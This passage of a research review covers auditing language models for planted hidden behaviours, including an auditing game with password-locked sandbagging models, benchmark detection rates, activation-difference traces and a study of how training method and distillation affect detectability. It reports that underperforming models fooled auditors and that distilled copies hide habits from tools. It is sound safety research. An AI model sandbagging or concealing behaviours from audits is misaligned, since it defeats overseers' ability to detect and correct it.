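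*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* found that investigators with access to both models did better than investigators with access to one when the models differed subtly. The investigators with both models failed to find a secretly trained behaviour, but the researchers attribute this to the model they tested rather than the method.

### Innocent models that looked guilty

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model that has none. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included models without the behaviour auditors were looking for. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages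 or overusing double negatives. A second team had to tell the two groups apart.

After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and linear probes, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They wrongly flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two underperforming ones. Transcripts and prompting misled them because the innocent models' odd behaviour looked suspicious and the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker model. The probes were more promising and correctly flagged one underperforming model on many tests, but double negatives also triggered them.

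In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability. This method exposed the model they had missed, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, and the auditors still got three of the five wrong.

The game was harder than AuditBench in that the first team was trying to defeat the auditors. It used only ten models, including five from a simpler trial round, so it gives no reliable detection rates. But it shows that false alarms can be as serious a problem as misses. AuditBench's scoring would not reveal this, because the investigator always submits ten guesses and wrong guesses are not penalised.

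### The value of a clean audit

Suppose that an auditor tests all ten guesses and confirms none of them. Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden behaviour before the audit, and let $q$ again be the audit's chance of finding one that exists. If the audit also flags a fraction $f$ of models without one, then after a clean result the probability is

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{p\,(1-q)+(1-p)(1-f)} .$$

With $p = 10\%$ and no false alarms, AuditBench's success rates give the following results:

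| Success rate used for $q$ | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22.2%, average on the hardest type of model | 8.0% |
| 51.3%, average on the easiest type | 5.1% |
| 86.6%, best tool on the easiest type | 1.5% |

A clean audit therefore hardly changes the probability for the hardest type of model. False alarms make a clean result even less informative. If the audit also flagged 20% of models without planted behaviours, the probability for the hardest type would be 9.8%, almost the same as before the audit.

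The 10% is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that a real hidden behaviour would be as easy to find as the planted ones, and that the auditor's tests of the ten guesses are reliable. Researchers have shown that models can be made to mislead auditing tools, and a detection rate measured on other models would not apply to those.

The original AuditBench models had one behaviour that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of investigations for anything unplanned. In about 20% of them, the audited model continued past its answer and invented the user's reply. Nearly all of these models had received the stronger training against confession, and a mistake in the data for that training caused the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, and the results above come from the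 corrected models. The behaviour was easy to find by reading transcripts, but it was not a goal, and it was far more conspicuous than a slight preference for one country's interests.

Repeating an audit helps less if it tends to miss the same behaviours each time. If ten audits with $q = 22.2\%$ were independent, all ten would miss a behaviour only about 8% of the time, and ten clean results would lower the probability that the behaviour is present from 10% to about 0.9%. But if the tool always finds the same 22.2% of behaviours and never finds the rest, ten clean results lower the probability only to 8%, the same as one. AuditBench's results lie between these extremes. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64.

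Adding a tool that misses different behaviours is therefore better than repeating the same audit. Petri's transcripts lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%, and with them the investigator found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, but it found the deference to users in 41. An auditor would probably miss fewer behaviours by running one audit with the transcripts and one without than by running the better of the two twice.

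## The same behaviour trained in seven ways

In AuditBench, the investigator found the same behaviours far more often in models trained on documents than in models trained on transcripts. This may be partly because narrow training leaves a trace of its subject in the activations, which an auditor can read even when the behaviour is absent.

### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for this trace on text that had nothing to do with the training. They ran the original model and the retrained one on the same 10,000 passages and recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference over all $N$ passages:

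$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{new}}_{j}(x)-\mathbf{h}^{\text{old}}_{j}(x)\right).$$

They read this vector in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt in which every word is followed by a copy of itself, so that the model tends to name whatever the vector represents. The second steers the model with the vector while it answers ordinary requests. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Patchscope returned words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the vector added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a line about cat coffee.

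They tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, most of which had learned false facts from invented documents. An AI investigator that had these readings and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training in 91% of the models. For 30% of the models, its answer included the specific details needed to score at least 4 out of 5. With 50 prompts but no readings, the corresponding figures were 39% and 1%.

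Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by shifting all its activations towards cakes, and the training data contains no other text on which that shift would make its predictions worse. To test this, they replaced the retrained model's activation along $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j$ with the original model's. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

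Broad chat training left little or no such trace, so the method's success on narrowly trained models is weak evidence that it would work on a commercial chatbot. Adding ordinary web text to the training data also weakened the trace. One web text for every ten documents made a large difference, and when there were as many web texts as documents, the investigator's average score never rose above 2. According to a comment on the first write-up, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, this is because a constant shift is no longer the best solution when unrelated text is present from the start.

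However, the added text also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, so the trace may have faded partly because there was less behaviour to detect.

### Matching models by behaviour

Suppose one model mentions submarines in 80% of its answers about war and another in 30%, and a tool detects the habit only in the first. Both models could encode the habit in the same way, but more weakly in the second. To learn about the encoding from the tool's results, researchers need models that mention submarines at similar rates.

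Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built such a set in *The Model Organism Lottery*. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They gave three harmless habits to two small models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The habits are giving false advice about baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer; favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up; and bringing submarines into answers about military subjects.

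Szablewski and colleagues planted each habit with up to seven training methods. Three of these give a finished model a further round of training on transcripts that show the habit, documents that describe it, or pairs of answers. Training on pairs, called direct preference optimisation, teaches the model to make the answer with the habit more likely than the one without it. Three more methods are versions of these with an equal amount of unrelated data added. The seventh, the integrated method, repeats a stage of OLMo's ordinary post-training, which uses about 378,000 pairs of answers, after changing or adding fewer than 2.5% of the pairs. Gemma received this stage as an extra round of training. The integrated method is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident.

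Szablewski and colleagues then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each habit were about equally strong. On 435 new prompts that should trigger the habit, nearly all versions came within six percentage points of the integrated one. On unrelated prompts, the habit appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. A language model that read ordinary answers to unrelated prompts could rarely guess the habit. The exceptions were the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, and the researchers left document-trained submarine models out of their main results.

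Matching the versions to within six percentage points is close for submarines but loose for Italian food. The OLMo versions favour Italian food in 9.2% to 14.5% of answers, compared with 3.0% before training, so training strengthened the habit almost twice as much in some versions as in others. The submarine models therefore give the cleanest comparison.

### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

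Szablewski and colleagues used four tools to read the differences between each trained model and an earlier version of it. The table gives the logit lens results for the OLMo submarine models. The last column is the share of probability that the lens gives to words related to the habit, counting only its 100 highest-ranked words.

| Training method | Answers with the habit | Probability on related words |
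|---|---|---|
| Integrated into post-training | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Pairs of answers, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Pairs of answers alone | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The integrated model shows the habit most often, yet the lens assigns words related to the habit only a twentieth of the probability it assigns them in the model trained on transcripts alone. All these figures come from the last layer, where the Jacobian lens and the logit lens are identical by construction, so they apply to both.

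The activation oracle tests were closer to a real audit. The oracle described the activation differences when asked generic questions, and a language model that did not know the habit tried to guess it from the descriptions. The guesses were right 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% of the time for the integrated ones. For steering, a similar language model compared answers written with and without the activation difference added, and a judge rated its guess from 1 to 5. The integrated model had the lowest or second-lowest score in nearly every comparison with either tool. The logit lens gave one contrary result. It ranked the integrated Italian-food model highest in its family, although only 2.4% of the probability was on related words.

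Apart from that, no training method reliably made models easy or hard to read. Training on transcripts alone produced the most readable submarine model, but for false baking advice, the transcript-trained OLMo models scored less than 0.05% with the lens, while the document-trained ones scored 2.1% and 2.4%. Some methods also ranked differently in OLMo and Gemma. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the submarine models on newly generated examples instead of rewritten existing ones, the habit became harder to read at the same strength. The order of the training data made little difference, but they tested this only on the baking models, which were already hard to read.

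Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect either. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it lowered the score substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. Minder and colleagues had found a clear drop, but they kept the number of documents fixed and let the behaviour weaken. Matching the strength of the behaviour may have removed part of that effect.

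All the tools depended heavily on having an earlier version of the model to compare with. For the submarine model trained on transcripts alone, the lens's result fell from 68.7% to less than 0.03% when it was applied to the model's own activations instead of the difference between the two versions' activations.

### Habits copied from another model

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. In some cases, an OLMo model with a habit answered a set of prompts and a clean Gemma model was trained on the answers. In other cases, the roles were reversed. They used two base models because a model trained on answers from a copy of itself can pick up the copy's preference even when the answers seem unrelated to that preference, as in the cat example.

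The copies' habits were harder to identify than those of the models they learned from, though about equally strong. The investigator with the activation oracle was right about the copies 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for the originals. For copies of models trained on pairs of answers, it was right 5.6% of the time. This is close to the false-alarm rate at one of the two layers tested, where judges looking for one habit wrongly reported it in models that had a different one up to 6.4% of the time.

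One explanation Szablewski and colleagues suggest is that a planted behaviour is often readable because the training data are written in an unnatural style. A distilled copy is trained on a model's ordinary answers, which don't have that style. But distillation doesn't always hide the behaviour. Copies of models that had only been prompted to show it scored high, although some of these copies also showed it on unrelated prompts or revealed it in their ordinary answers.

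### Sparse autoencoders on the same models

An earlier version of the paper, which covered 54 models, used SAEs as one of its main tools. The later version covers them only in an appendix, because Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal. The team ran twelve trained models on 50 general-knowledge prompts, using a public dictionary of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma. For each model, they took the features whose activity had risen most compared with the original Gemma, up to 150, and counted how many had labels related to the habit.

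To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they also counted labels related to habits that the models did not have. Only one of the twelve models exceeded its chance threshold, and only narrowly, with related labels on 6.2% of its features against a threshold of 5.7%. The best Italian-food model scored 7.0%, below its threshold of 7.5%. These comparisons are imprecise because each threshold is based on only seven control scores.

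When the prompts concerned military subjects without mentioning submarines, however, all five submarine models exceeded the chance level for features about submarines. The dictionary therefore did have relevant features, and they failed to stand out earlier at least partly because the general prompts did not bring them into use. For Italian food, only one of seven models exceeded chance with prompts about food, and on only one of two measures.

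An auditor who already suspected something odd about military subjects could have found the submarine habit this way. But even this test failed without the original Gemma for comparison, because that model also exceeded the threshold.

### Other reasons for a low score

A low score could mean that a model spreads the habit over many directions or encodes it nonlinearly. It could also mean that the tool is poor, or that the habit leaves no trace on unrelated prompts, which most of the tests used.

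The models' small size does not seem to be the main reason for the missing traces, though it could matter, since a larger model might represent a habit more cleanly. Minder and colleagues found clear traces in models with a billion parameters, whereas Wang, Bau and Wallace found almost none in a model with eight billion (*How to train your model organism*, 2026). They had trained it to give biased medical answers, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient was a woman. Their training data included similar cases without the trigger, where the model had to give the original answer. A constant shift would not have helped with those cases, which may be why so little trace remained.

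The same researchers repeated Minder and colleagues' Patchscope test on 19 of the OLMo models from the *Lottery*. Two of the seven baking models were trained on documents, and for these more than 20% of the words the test returned were relevant. Almost none were relevant for the other five. Those five gave the false advice slightly more often than the first two, so the trace must have come from the documents rather than from the strength of the behaviour. Only five of the 19 models had more than 1% relevant words.

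Wang, Bau and Wallace also found that training can damage a model's general abilities, and that damaged models can be harder to interpret. The logit lens's score on the models' own activations had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with the quality of ordinary chat. Most of this correlation arises because models trained on pairs of answers did better on all three measures. The lens scores were also tiny, and neither the activation oracles nor the lens on activation differences showed a comparable relation, so damage is a poor explanation for the large gaps between the submarine models.

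### Measurements that could separate the explanations

To estimate how widely training spread the habit over the weights, researchers could break the weight change into terms from strongest to weakest, as in the work on AuditBench, and add them to the original model one at a time until the habit appeared. Needing more terms would suggest a wider spread. The *Lottery* models suit this test because Szablewski and colleagues let training change all the weights freely.

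However, a change that is complex in the weights can still be simple in the activations. The rank of a weight matrix counts the directions it can act on across all possible inputs, and prompts about war may involve only a few of those directions. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) describes a network trained on three tasks in which every weight matrix contributed to all three. Decomposing the matrices could not separate the tasks, although they used cleanly separable parts of the network's activations.

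Removing directions from the activations would be a more direct test. On prompts that trigger the habit, researchers could find the direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ that best predicts it, then remove that direction at every layer:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}} .$$

If the habit persisted, they would look for another direction and repeat the process, checking each time that removing random directions had less effect and that the model still wrote coherently. The number of directions they had to remove would roughly measure how distributed the habit is. They should not aim for zero mentions of submarines, because OLMo mentions them in 20.7% of answers about military subjects even without the training.

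*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies one such removal to a behaviour it calls derailing, in an 80-layer model. Removing a single direction at every layer reduced derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 answers in one test and from 23 to 5 of 50 in another. The remaining cases might depend on other directions or come from an imprecise estimate of the first one. The two tests used directions fitted on different examples, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. If both were noisy estimates of one true direction, with independent errors, removing either would leave about 18% of the true signal. Researchers would need to rule out imprecise estimation before counting further directions as evidence of a distributed encoding.

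If many components each contribute a little, researchers also need to remove them in groups. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) counts a component as the single place where a computation happens only if removing it reduces the effect by at least 80% and other conditions are met. A scan of 38 components on two similar mathematical tasks found a concentrated mechanism for one task and a distributed one for the other. For the distributed mechanism, the researchers chose a set of four components in advance and tested them together, but the set met only a weaker standard.

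Linear and nonlinear probes could show what form the information takes. In the Italian-food models, the habit is rare and largely random on any given prompt, so a probe should predict how likely it is rather than whether it appears in one answer. Researchers could estimate this likelihood by sampling many answers to each prompt. They would also need to fit the same probes to the original model, because a question about naval warfare makes submarines likely in any model.

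If a linear probe predicted the habit well where the lenses and oracles had failed, the information would be present in a simple form, and the failure would have come from those tools or from the prompts. If only a nonlinear probe succeeded, and it also worked on new kinds of prompts, a nonlinear encoding would become more plausible. If neither probe succeeded, the layer might lack the information, or the probes might have had too few examples.

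*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) sets up a related comparison of ten linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles. The researchers trained a model to have a marker that stands for its awareness of being tested, which gives them a known state to look for. They fit every method on the original model before applying it to the trained one, so that a flexible method cannot just learn what the marker means.

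Szablewski and colleagues made none of these three measurements on their own models, and nobody seems to have combined them on models with matched behaviour. The *Lottery* models and their training data are public, so other researchers could do this without training new models.
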